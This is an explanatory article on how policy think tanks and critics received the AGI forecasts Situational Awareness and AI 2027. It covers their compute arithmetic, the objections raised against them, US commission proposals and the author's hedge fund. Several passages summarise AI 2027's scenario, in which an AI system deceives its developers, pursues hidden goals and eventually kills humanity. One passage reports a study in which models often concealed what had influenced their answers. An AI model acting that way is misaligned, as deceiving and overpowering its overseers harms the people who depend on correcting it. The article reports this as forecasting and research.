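# How policy think tanks received Situational Awareness and AI 2027

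## What the two works claim and what they ask of governments

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are long forecasts of how soon artificial intelligence will overtake people at mental work and how governments will react. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. All six hold short timelines, the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive within a few years. AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work at or above the level of skilled humans. They expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, to come soon after, and think governments are nowhere near ready for it.

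Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when he wrote his essays. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay in The New Atlantis, Aschenbrenner says he had asked outsiders for feedback on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He has also said that a memo he sent the board about foreign espionage was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI denies this. He launched an investment fund alongside the essays.

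The series is 165 pages long, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) puts it at about 50,000 words. According to Fortune (2025), AI safety circles already knew Aschenbrenner's writing, but to most people he seemed to appear overnight. The series' title refers to the few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, who Aschenbrenner thinks can see what is coming. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

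### Counting the OOMs

The opening essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares the abilities of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, roughly to those of a preschooler, and GPT-4's, from 2023, to those of a smart high-school student. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison imperfect. He reasons that if we can measure what went into that jump, we can ask whether as much again will go in by the end of 2027. A second jump of the same size would bring models to around the level of experts with PhDs, or beyond it.

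Situational Awareness measures growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a threefold increase is about half an OOM and a hundredfold increase is two. It counts both the raw computing power used to train a model and algorithmic efficiency. If a better method gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power, that adds one OOM of "effective compute", just as buying ten times as many chips would. Both have grown by about half an OOM a year on the long-run trends it cites, most of which come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

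| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | After GPT-4, to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (sum) | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner's ranges add up, but his best guess of five orders of magnitude (OOMs), a 100,000-fold increase, is harder to reach. Half an OOM a year from chips and half from algorithms makes four OOMs over four years, a 10,000-fold increase. By his own numbers, the fifth requires a third OOM of computing power, which means a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He calls such a cluster plausible and reports a rumour that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning one. He illustrates the scale by saying that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train its equal in a minute. On the trend rates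 alone it would take about 13 minutes, still a huge speedup. But four OOMs is also less than the low end of the previous jump, so his claim that a similar jump will follow needs more support than the straight trend lines he asks readers to trust.

Part of the difference could come from what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", which he leaves out of the sum because nobody can measure it on the same scale. It means making fairly inexpensive changes that release abilities a model already has but its developers have not yet drawn out. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers can improve its results on mathematics problems more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the same underlying GPT-4 model went from 5% on its set of agentic tasks to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and supporting software.

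He thinks the largest untapped gain would come from giving models more time to think. In 2024 a model could use a few hundred words of connected reasoning, which he equates with a few minutes of human work. Millions of words would correspond to months. In a study of the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra thinking had the same effect as one OOM of extra training, and he infers that four OOMs of thinking might equal about three of training. One board game is weak evidence for this, and he presents it only as an "if". In his view, these changes turn the chatbot into an agent that an employer can treat like a remote worker, one that takes on a project and comes back weeks later.

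Aschenbrenner concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", and elsewhere in the essay he says more firmly that we are on course for it. The obstacle he takes most seriously is a shortage of training data. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while a simple clean-up of the largest public crawl of the web leaves about 30 trillion, and repeating the same text soon stops helping. He sees a "very real chance" that this shortage stalls progress. He bets that it won't, because the labs have overcome earlier obstacles and because AlphaGo, the Go program, first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself.

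### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's test for AGI is whether a system could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Robotics, medicine and law can come later. He explains why this job matters so much in the second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He estimates that the chips running models in 2027 could support the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading lab. If they made algorithmic progress ten times faster, a decade of progress would arrive within a year. At half an order of magnitude a year, that is five orders of magnitude, another leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 but starting from expert level. This is the intelligence explosion, the rapid and compounding progress that would follow once AI systems do AI research themselves.

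Situational Awareness discusses objections at length. The most serious is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a hundred million automated researchers would all be waiting for the same computers. Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury argued to him that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet add little to progress at the frontier, presumably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and none of them have access to the labs' accumulated know-how. He adds that automated researchers would waste fewer experiments, since they could check every line of code and guess the results before running them.

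Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years, while the relevant staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. He concludes that each round of progress would add more automated research effort than the next round requires.

The tenfold speed-up in Situational Awareness is a judgement with no measurement behind it. Aschenbrenner presents it as modest because it assumes that a roughly million-fold increase in research effort speeds up progress by only a factor of ten. But if experiments are the main limit, the size of the workforce is a poor guide to the speed of progress. He also allows for a slower version, in which partly automated research goes up to twice as fast in 2026 or 2027 and three times as fast a year later. The tenfold pace and superintelligence then arrive in 2028 or 2029.

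### What Aschenbrenner wants from Washington

If that timetable is even roughly right, security at a few companies in San Francisco and London becomes a concern for governments. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner says the scenario that worries him most is China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and using them to start its own. He considers protecting the labs' research secrets even more urgent, because he believes the methods behind AGI were taking shape in 2024 and could leak within 12 to 24 months. Google DeepMind, which he thinks may have the best security of any lab, had published a security scale from level 0 to level 4 and rated itself at level 0.

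He wants labs protected the way military secrets are, with data centres that have no outside connection, research staff who work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He doubts that companies will do this unprompted, because a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for security falls behind its rivals, even though the country gains if every lab accepts it. He also doubts that they could, and cites an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made getting the weights its top priority, it would probably succeed even against an all-out private effort to protect them.

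In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead over China of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000. China might close the gap, he writes, by building power stations faster than the United States can and by stealing the algorithms. He concludes that "the United States must win".

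In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to lead for the sake of safety. He argues that a two-year lead would let it pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that it still controlled its systems, but that it would not dare to pause with a lead of only two months. He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" because either side would gain too much by breaking out of it. He can imagine a bargain on American terms, in which other countries share the peaceful benefits and give up their own superintelligence projects.

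He expects all this to lead to a government-led AGI effort in the United States by 2027 or 2028, which he calls The Project. In the essay of that name, he compares the coming change of mood to March 2020, when a country that had ignored Covid shut down within weeks and Congress approved trillions of dollars. He doesn't insist on nationalisation, and suggests that the labs might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the government much as Boeing works with the Defense Department.

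Aschenbrenner both predicts The Project and calls for it. He says twice that his main claim is descriptive, that The Project will happen whether we like it or not. But he also calls it the only sane option, wants it to start early, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

### AI 2027

AI 2027 is instead a story, told in dated instalments that cover the next few years. Kokotajlo, who wrote it with four colleagues, is the only former OpenAI researcher in the group. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. The other three already had some ties to policy organisations: Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean had been a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Eli Lifland led the all-time rankings of the forecasting programme at RAND, one of the oldest American think tanks. The group drafted the story one period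 at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft out and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order burritos but make mistakes, while specialised coding agents quietly begin to save programmers hours or days. By the end of 2025, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is building the largest data centres in the world. Its model Agent-1 takes about 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4. That increase of 2.3 orders of magnitude is already slightly more than the growth in computing power that Aschenbrenner thought very likely by the end of 2027.

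OpenBrain then puts its agents to work on AI research, and each generation speeds up development of the next. Early in 2027 China, short of chips and falling behind, steals the weights of Agent-2. Over the following months the agents take over the coding and then most of the research, until the company's staff can barely follow what their systems are doing. In the autumn the staff find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them and has goals other than the ones they tried to give it. The news leaks, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China only months behind.

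In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the committee continues with Agent-4, which builds a successor that serves its own aims. The government gives the successor more and more control of the economy and the armed forces, and around 2030 the AI systems kill off humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. The United States pools its companies' computing power to protect its lead, solves enough of the control problem to build a superintelligence that obeys, and reaches a deal with China. Humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power. The race ending was written first, and the slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

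### What the year 2027 meant

The title of AI 2027 has caused a good deal of confusion. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, they explained that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for AGI. Their median years, by which each gave AGI a 50% chance, were somewhat later.

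An invented example shows how the mode and the median can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 44% over later years and never. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. This forecaster can write a sincere story about 2027 and still see a 75% chance that AGI comes later or not at all. An official who reads the title AI 2027 as "AGI in 2027" has misunderstood what the authors believed. Their forecast also moved both earlier and later in the months after publication.

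Aschenbrenner takes a similar position. In an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he says that reasonable people can disagree about the median year for AGI, but that the most likely year should fall late in this decade, because spending on computing can't keep multiplying for long. Compute is growing by orders of magnitude now, he argues, and if AGI doesn't arrive within five to ten years, it might be a long way off.

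### A race to win, or a race that ends badly

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner asks the American government to secure the AI labs, help them build faster than China, and take charge before the intelligence explosion starts. AI 2027 makes no explicit requests of governments. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy, and they invite others to publish rival scenarios. Still, the story is hard to read without drawing a moral, because one committee vote leads to extinction and the opposite vote leads to survival. They are probably sincere in not recommending a policy, and this leaves readers free to draw different morals.

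The two works are closer on policy than the words "race" and "slowdown" suggest. The theft Aschenbrenner most fears is a turning point in the plot of AI 2027, so both give readers reason to want better security at the labs. Both also treat a lead over China as time that can be used for safety when needed. They differ on whether anyone would use it that way. Aschenbrenner trusts an American chain of command to slow down if its lead is large enough. In the race ending of AI 2027, the Americans are ahead and can see the warning signs, but they press on because they fear China. Aschenbrenner sees that danger too, but he associates it with a neck-and-neck contest and proposes a longer lead as the solution.

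### How such works reach officials

Neither work came out of a think tank. Think tanks are organisations that study public policy and try to get their conclusions adopted. They are funded by donors, companies or government contracts, and some have a clear political leaning. Their staff publish reports, testify before committees of Congress, and brief officials and their aides in private. Some later take government jobs and bring their ideas with them. A think tank that takes up an essay from the internet can therefore bring it to officials whom its author would not reach alone.

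The influence of the two works is hard to trace because private briefings leave few records and many people were worrying about AI and China at the same time. A claim of influence needs a document that names the work or a statement from the person it supposedly influenced. Published responses also differ in how much they prove.

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) replies directly to one of the two works, questioning the assumptions behind the prediction of AGI by 2027. It appeared in August 2024 in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

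A passing citation names the work without examining it. For example, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) has a single sentence crediting Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" with taking the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, said that most of the audience had probably seen AI 2027. Such citations are evidence that people knew the works, but not that the works changed anyone's mind.

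A 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, warns that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI labs and that secure data centres take years to build. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument, but the commentary mentions neither him nor AI 2027, and the similarity alone doesn't show that he influenced it. RAND had published a report on securing model weights before his essays came out, and he recommends it in *Lock Down the Labs* as the best public resource on the subject.

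## June to October 2024: the first policy replies to Situational Awareness

When Aschenbrenner published his essays on 4 June 2024, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) had already urged Washington to prepare for AGI and to reach it before China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chairs SCSP, a non-profit organisation that grew out of a government commission on AI and national security. The group released its strategy blueprint on 29 May, according to its announcement, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases A Vision for Competitiveness* (2024).

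SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) follows the form of NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that set out the American strategy for containing the Soviet Union. The paper has much in common with *Situational Awareness*. SCSP expects other nations to try to reach AGI first, and says it is critical to succeed between 2025 and 2030. It describes the competition with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as existential. It also expects AI agents that make plans, remember more and use digital tools, which is close to Aschenbrenner's remote worker. It cites the Manhattan Project and the rapid rollout of Covid vaccines as examples of what the United States can do in an emergency. SCSP wants safeguards, but because rivals are trying to reach AGI first, it thinks it "imperative that the AGI narrative does not predominantly focus on the risks".

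SCSP was much vaguer about AGI itself. It describes AGI as general ability in virtually all tasks, based on knowledge that exceeds all of humanity's, and notes that only some people set the threshold that high. Aschenbrenner's test, a system that can do an AI researcher's job, is easier to pass. The blueprint's passage on "The Road to AGI" doesn't give a year for AGI's arrival or describe an intelligence explosion. SCSP writes only that if some form of AGI is approaching, history will favour the nations that have prepared for it. AGI is also just one of the blueprint's concerns, alongside national programmes for fusion power, biological defence, laser communications and 500 advanced factories.

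SCSP's recommendations were also modest. It wanted a task force of officials, legislators, company leaders and academics to write a national AGI strategy, a much smaller step than The Project. The task force would work out where the United States stood and what was holding it back, plan for the effects on jobs and schools, propose rules, and coordinate with allies. SCSP also wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion in 2026, about a third of the price of the single training cluster that Aschenbrenner's best guess depends on.

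Six days is too short for either side to have borrowed from the other's published text, so the blueprint is a parallel argument. The blueprint also makes later claims of influence harder to establish, because people in Washington had at least one earlier document that put AGI, China and the Manhattan Project together when a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI that November. Aschenbrenner added a date and an account of how AGI would turn into superintelligence. SCSP gave its own date in January 2025, when it wrote in its *AGI Memo* (2025) that it expected "the next level of AGI" within months, citing an essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

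### Kannegieter's four leaps of faith

In a Lawfare article of 2 August 2024, Trent Kannegieter argued that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on four "leaps of faith": that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-school student, that models could reason, that training data wouldn't run short, and that researchers would stop models from making things up. He didn't consider any of these problems unsolvable, but he thought solving them would take new tools and more time than Aschenbrenner allowed.

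Kannegieter's reply reached policy readers through Lawfare, but he worked in industry rather than at a think tank. He was chief of staff of a division at Blue River Technology, an agricultural robotics company, and was about to start law school at Yale. A brief search found no reply that year from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works on technology policy. It is unclear whether larger organisations such as Brookings or the Center for Strategic and International Studies answered Aschenbrenner in 2024.

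Kannegieter objects to the high-school comparison, arguing that capable teenagers could do many jobs that GPT-4 couldn't. They can drive, and can serve customers at a car dealership without causing a viral disaster. They are also unlikely to invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend thickening pizza sauce with glue. But a typical teenager can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter. He concludes that putting people and models on one scale hides the differences that limit what models can do.

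That objection has held up better than some of its examples. Counting OOMs measures how much more has gone into a model, and Aschenbrenner needs the human comparison to predict what the model will be able to do. If GPT-4 was never at the level of a high-school student, another jump of the same size needn't produce an expert. Aschenbrenner could answer that he only needs models to be good at AI research. But then the date depends on the models' weakest skill among those the job requires, and comparing models with the average schoolchild does very little to predict that.

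Kannegieter's boldest claim in the article, and the one that has aged worst, was that large language models can't reason. He argued that they predict text from correlations in their training data and fail on problems unlike anything in it. Several experiments supported him. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" couldn't then complete "B is", and larger models did no better. GPT-4 never got above 10% accuracy in arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits. On the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of wordless puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, the best model score in July 2024 was 43%, compared with a human average of 84%.

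Kannegieter also disputed one of the other side's better-known results. In 2023, researchers mapped places using data that a language model generated. Cities clustered on or near the right continents, and the researchers concluded that the model had a "world model", an internal picture of how things are arranged. Kannegieter argued that correlation alone would produce this. Texts mention Dallas alongside Houston far more often than alongside Hamburg, so a system that only tracks which words occur together would also place the two Texan cities near each other. The map also put some cities hundreds of miles out to sea.

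Kannegieter had offered ARC as a measure of what matters for AGI, and as proof that Aschenbrenner was wrong to say we were running out of tests. In two years, models' scores on it rose from about half the human average to well above that average. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, as the original puzzles are now called. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, gives a similar history for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best-known score was about 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote, and he predicted that models would beat the test within a generation or two. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 94.3%. Dubach's page is a personal blog that scores the essay's forecasts, so it is weaker evidence than the ARC figure, but both show large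 gains.

Developers had two years to train models on puzzles like these, which may explain part of the rise. Even so, Kannegieter's claim that models can't reason at all can hold only if "reasoning" means something that no test of performance could detect. Kannegieter sometimes leans towards that meaning, and twice treats reasoning and "consciousness" as nearly the same thing. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require conscious machines. Very elaborate pattern matching would be enough for AI research, provided its answers stay correct on problems nobody has seen before.

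### Data, fabrication and "unhobbling"

Kannegieter's worries about data went further than the shortage Aschenbrenner had acknowledged. Analysts put the median date for exhausting high-quality public text at 2028. Courts might restrict the use of some training data sooner, since the New York Times and Getty Images were suing over the use of their work in training. AI-generated text was also spreading online, and models that train on too much of it can get worse. Most expertise, moreover, has never been on the internet. Kannegieter quotes two writers who point out that a master chef or the basketball player LeBron James may not be able to explain their skills.

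It is too early to judge the 2028 forecast, and it was never a very strong argument against AGI by 2027, since a median of 2028 gives the text at least even odds of lasting until that year. Developers have also partly worked around the limited supply of text. Dubach reports that many recent gains have come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, rather than from a larger first round of training on text. Aschenbrenner had bet on roughly this approach when he pointed to AlphaGo.

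Kannegieter also objects to the AlphaGo comparison. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so the program's play can always be scored, but most real work has no such score. He adds that the talk Aschenbrenner cites makes this point within minutes. The objection now looks about half right. Mathematics and programming do offer something like a final score, because proofs can be checked and code can be tested. Cooking and management offer much less of one. AI research is somewhere in between. An experiment yields a number, but it may not be clear for a year whether it was the right experiment, and much of what a good researcher knows about choosing experiments is never written down. If anything slows an intelligence explosion, this difficulty seems more likely to do so than a shortage of web pages.

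The other objection that has held up is about reliability. Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. Kannegieter points out that the word appears only once in the series. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called hallucinations "an inherent feature" of these models, and Kannegieter argues that even a small rate of fabrication would ruin an automated researcher, because the researcher would build new work on its own fabrications.

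Errors add up quickly over a long project. Suppose a project takes 100 steps, and a system gets each one right 99% of the time but never notices its mistakes. It will finish without an error about 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, that chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. High scores on ARC or GPQA don't prove that a system can complete a long project, because those questions are short and a mistake on one doesn't carry over to the next.

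The bad result in this example depends on the assumption that the system never notices a mistake. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again, so its mistakes needn't accumulate. Where there is no quick way to check the work, someone has to read it, and the model's own account of its reasoning may not help much. Dubach cites tests in which two models from early 2025 were given hints that influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

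Kannegieter's argument against "unhobbling" was weaker. He argued that Aschenbrenner's proposed fixes assumed the abilities they were supposed to release. Internet access, for example, doesn't enable a model to tell which pages to trust, and writing out a chain of reasoning only helps a model that can choose the right intermediate questions and answer each correctly. He also noted that Aschenbrenner's language becomes tentative here, with phrases such as "It actually seems possible that".

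Within months OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with predicting this kind of model. Such models probably account for much of the improvement on reasoning tests, though the scores alone can't show how much. Kannegieter had expected the limits of models' reasoning to restrict what extra thinking time could achieve, but the extra time seems to have improved their reasoning.

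### What a false deadline could justify

Kannegieter worried about what governments might do if they believed the date. If leaders think that a contest for survival will be over in a few years, he wrote, they "could potentially rationalize almost anything to win the AI race". He cited as precedents the red scares, which wrecked lives and careers, and the domino theory, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam and into supporting coups in Latin America. With AI, he thought governments might nationalise the labs, shut out foreign researchers, and ban some large models. He thought such steps could stifle the research and cooperation that would make AI safer.

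He argued that a delay of ten years would change the advice, and that AGI would still arrive much earlier than most researchers expected. In the survey he cites, AI researchers gave 2060 as the date by which work like their own had a 50% chance of being automated, and a date in the 2100s for all human labour. He mentions doubts about the survey, including the chance that respondents expected faster progress than non-respondents. Ten more years would allow time for technical safety work and building trust between governments.

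Kannegieter's warning depends on the claim that the stakes are false, and he says little about the opposite mistake, in which officials plan for the 2040s and AGI arrives in 2028. His argument is strongest against measures that make sense only on a short deadline, such as a hurried nationalisation, and much weaker against guarding model weights, which would be worth doing even if AGI were fifteen years off. Aschenbrenner asked for both, and an official who doubted his date could have accepted the security advice without supporting The Project.

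### Whether the label creates the race

Another critic thought the essays would be dangerous even if their timeline was right. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), posted on 15 July under a username on forums popular with AI-safety researchers, argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to describe.

The argument comes from securitisation theory in international relations. The theory holds that a problem becomes a security matter only when somebody with authority declares it a threat to the survival of something people value, and the relevant audience agrees. Measures that would normally be out of the question then become acceptable. In Deogin's example, hardly anyone would consider bombing a neighbouring country's power station if its smoke killed ten of their citizens a year, but bombing a launch site would be a serious option if the same country fired a missile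 that killed five.

It matters, then, whose survival is thought to be at stake. Deogin relies on Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis on how great powers responded to ten possible threats to humanity, from atomic energy to the loss of biodiversity. Sometimes governments treated the problem as a danger to everyone and accepted limits on themselves, as they did with the ozone hole and partly with biological weapons. When each saw it mainly as a danger from the other side, they tended to compete, and the common threat remained or grew. The standard example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It failed partly because the Soviet Union wouldn't give up building a bomb while the United States already had one.

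Deogin then places Aschenbrenner firmly on the national side. "National security" occurs 31 times in Aschenbrenner's text and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to the race with China and only one clearly refers to AGI's danger to humanity. Counting words is crude, but the conclusion is hard to dispute because Aschenbrenner writes that the United States must win.

On this view, a pause or a joint international project starts to look like surrender. Aschenbrenner wants to use the lead to work on safety, but that probably wouldn't happen, because a security establishment that believes it is in a race finds it hard to stop, just as the Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb effort had failed. And if superintelligence could defeat even nuclear deterrents, as Aschenbrenner suggests, a rival that believed him would have a reason to attack before anyone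 finished building it. Deogin also argues against him from the cost of AGI. If only a huge government programme can pay for AGI, then persuading governments to launch one brings it closer, and without that persuasion it might be much further away.

One reader who replied under *Against Aschenbrenner* agreed that Aschenbrenner had overstated his case by calling his conclusion inevitable, but still thought he was more likely to be right about what to do. Another complained that Deogin's term for putting the nation first already included failure to deal with the threat, which made the harm true by definition. Deogin conceded that the wording was poor. A reader also objected on practical grounds, seeing no political support for a pause or a treaty, and thought national-security officials might be the only people able to make Republicans take AI risk seriously. Deogin answered that the weakness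 of the better option didn't make a bad one safe, and that ordinary regulation was still available.

That last exchange seems to be the central disagreement, and Sears's cases don't resolve it. Hostility between great powers could cause both the talk of national security and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the talk wouldn't change much. The SCSP blueprint also complicates Deogin's argument. SCSP, which was inspired by former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and dedicated the document to him, was describing AGI as a prize in an existential contest before Aschenbrenner published any of his series, so he may have strengthened this way of thinking but didn't introduce it.

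Later policy fits neither of them very well. By May 2026, according to Dubach, the labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't approved trillions for AGI, and no coalition of democracies had formed around it. The Trump administration had scrapped one set of chip-export rules and agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Officials who believed national survival depended on beating China to AGI would be unlikely to allow those sales. But officials could still use the language of a race to argue against regulation. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, worried about this and told Fortune that people in Washington who wanted to accelerate at all costs would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

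It is unclear how many officials had read Situational Awareness. In July 2024 Deogin wasn't sure that Aschenbrenner mattered much outside AI-safety circles, and noted that The Economist had run an article about situational awareness without naming him. Fortune later reported that unnamed policymakers and national-security officials had passed the essays around, and that Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, had praised the series on social media. Her praise shows that the essays had reached Trump's family, but not that they affected a decision.

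### The fund

Critics were also suspicious because Aschenbrenner stood to make money if people believed him. Kannegieter noted in his opening paragraphs that Aschenbrenner was raising millions for an investment fund built on the same thesis. The fund shares the essays' name, and its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. In a podcast that accompanied the launch, Aschenbrenner said that if markets took AGI seriously tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

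The fund bought shares in chip makers, power companies and data-centre businesses, and bet against industries it expected AI to leave behind. These holdings make the conflict of interest worse because Aschenbrenner was urging the government to help build data centres and power stations quickly, and the companies he had invested in would profit if it did, whether or not AGI followed.

Aschenbrenner's friends see the fund as evidence that he is sincere. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate, told Fortune that Aschenbrenner was putting his money where his mouth is, and a spokesperson for the fund said that almost all of his net worth was in it. Some former colleagues at OpenAI were unconvinced. One said that Aschenbrenner either no longer took the danger of AI very seriously or was arguably being disingenuous. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic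 network with close ties to AI safety, said that a large enough fund supplies capital to the race its founder is warning about.

Both sides can be right, because someone who believes a forecast will bet on it and then want others to believe it too. Aschenbrenner's financial stake is a good reason to check his numbers, but not to think they are wrong. The computing-power trends in the essays mostly come from public sources that anyone can check. Readers should probably be most careful where he had no data, as with the tenfold speed-up of research.

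The bet paid off for two years. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and was managing more than $1.5 billion by autumn. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* reports a further gain of 270% between January and May 2026. The fund's assets peaked at $45 billion, according to *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse* (Singh, 2026).

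AI shares fell in July 2026. Buchwald (2026) explains in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* that the fund had borrowed money to buy shares, which multiplies losses as well as gains. In a hypothetical case, a fund with $10 billion of its investors' money borrows another $20 billion and puts all $30 billion into chip makers. A 30% fall then costs it $9 billion, nine-tenths of what the investors put in, even if the shares recover a month later. On 30 July Aschenbrenner's fund had to sell most of its publicly traded holdings to Citadel, a larger rival, at a steep discount. By Singh's estimate, around $10 billion remained, most of it in private companies, including Anthropic.

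The fund's gains and losses are both weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, though anyone who had treated the gains as proof of the forecast now had to explain the losses. Share prices reflect what investors expect AI companies to earn, and a fund that borrows heavily can fail in one bad month even if its forecast proves right over the decade. The collapse does damage Aschenbrenner's reputation for judging risk, which some of his authority with investors had come to depend on.

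Aschenbrenner made a new $400 million bet a week after the sale, according to Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (2026). The fund's filing for the end of September listed positions worth $1.58 billion, but about two-thirds of that was the value of shares on which it held options, which usually cost far less than the shares. Shares in several of the companies fell sharply in October. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that he was nonetheless exploring plans to rebuild the fund and trade with borrowed money again.

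## November 2024 to April 2025: the AGI "Manhattan Project" proposal and its critics

In its annual report, published on 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed that the United States pursue AGI as it had once pursued the atomic bomb. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The commission can't pass laws or fund programmes, but its annual reports go to the leaders of both chambers, and all twelve commissioners voted for the 2024 report.

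The proposal closely resembled The Project, which Aschenbrenner had described five months earlier, and some of his readers assumed that the commissioners got the idea from him. They may have, but no commissioner is on record as saying so, and the recommendation omits much of what he considered most urgent.

### What the commission asked for

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners considered most important. The first of those ten is for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The second is to end duty-free entry for online purchases worth less than $800.

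The AGI recommendation called for Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also called for the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system for defence orders. A chip maker has to fill a DX-rated order before its other customers' orders.

The commissioners didn't say what the programme would cost, who would run it or when it should finish. Michael Kuiken, one of the twelve commissioners, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that they had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pictured contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on industry. Aschenbrenner had suggested something similar when he compared the labs' future relationship with the government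 to Boeing's.

The commission's definition of AGI is also a problem because it sets two different thresholds. It first describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is fairly close to the usual meaning. It then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. A system could match skilled people at everything without beating the best of them at anything. Such a system would complete the programme under the first half of the definition, but the programme might still have years to run under the second. The commission's staff still quoted the 2024 definition in USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on China's open AI models.

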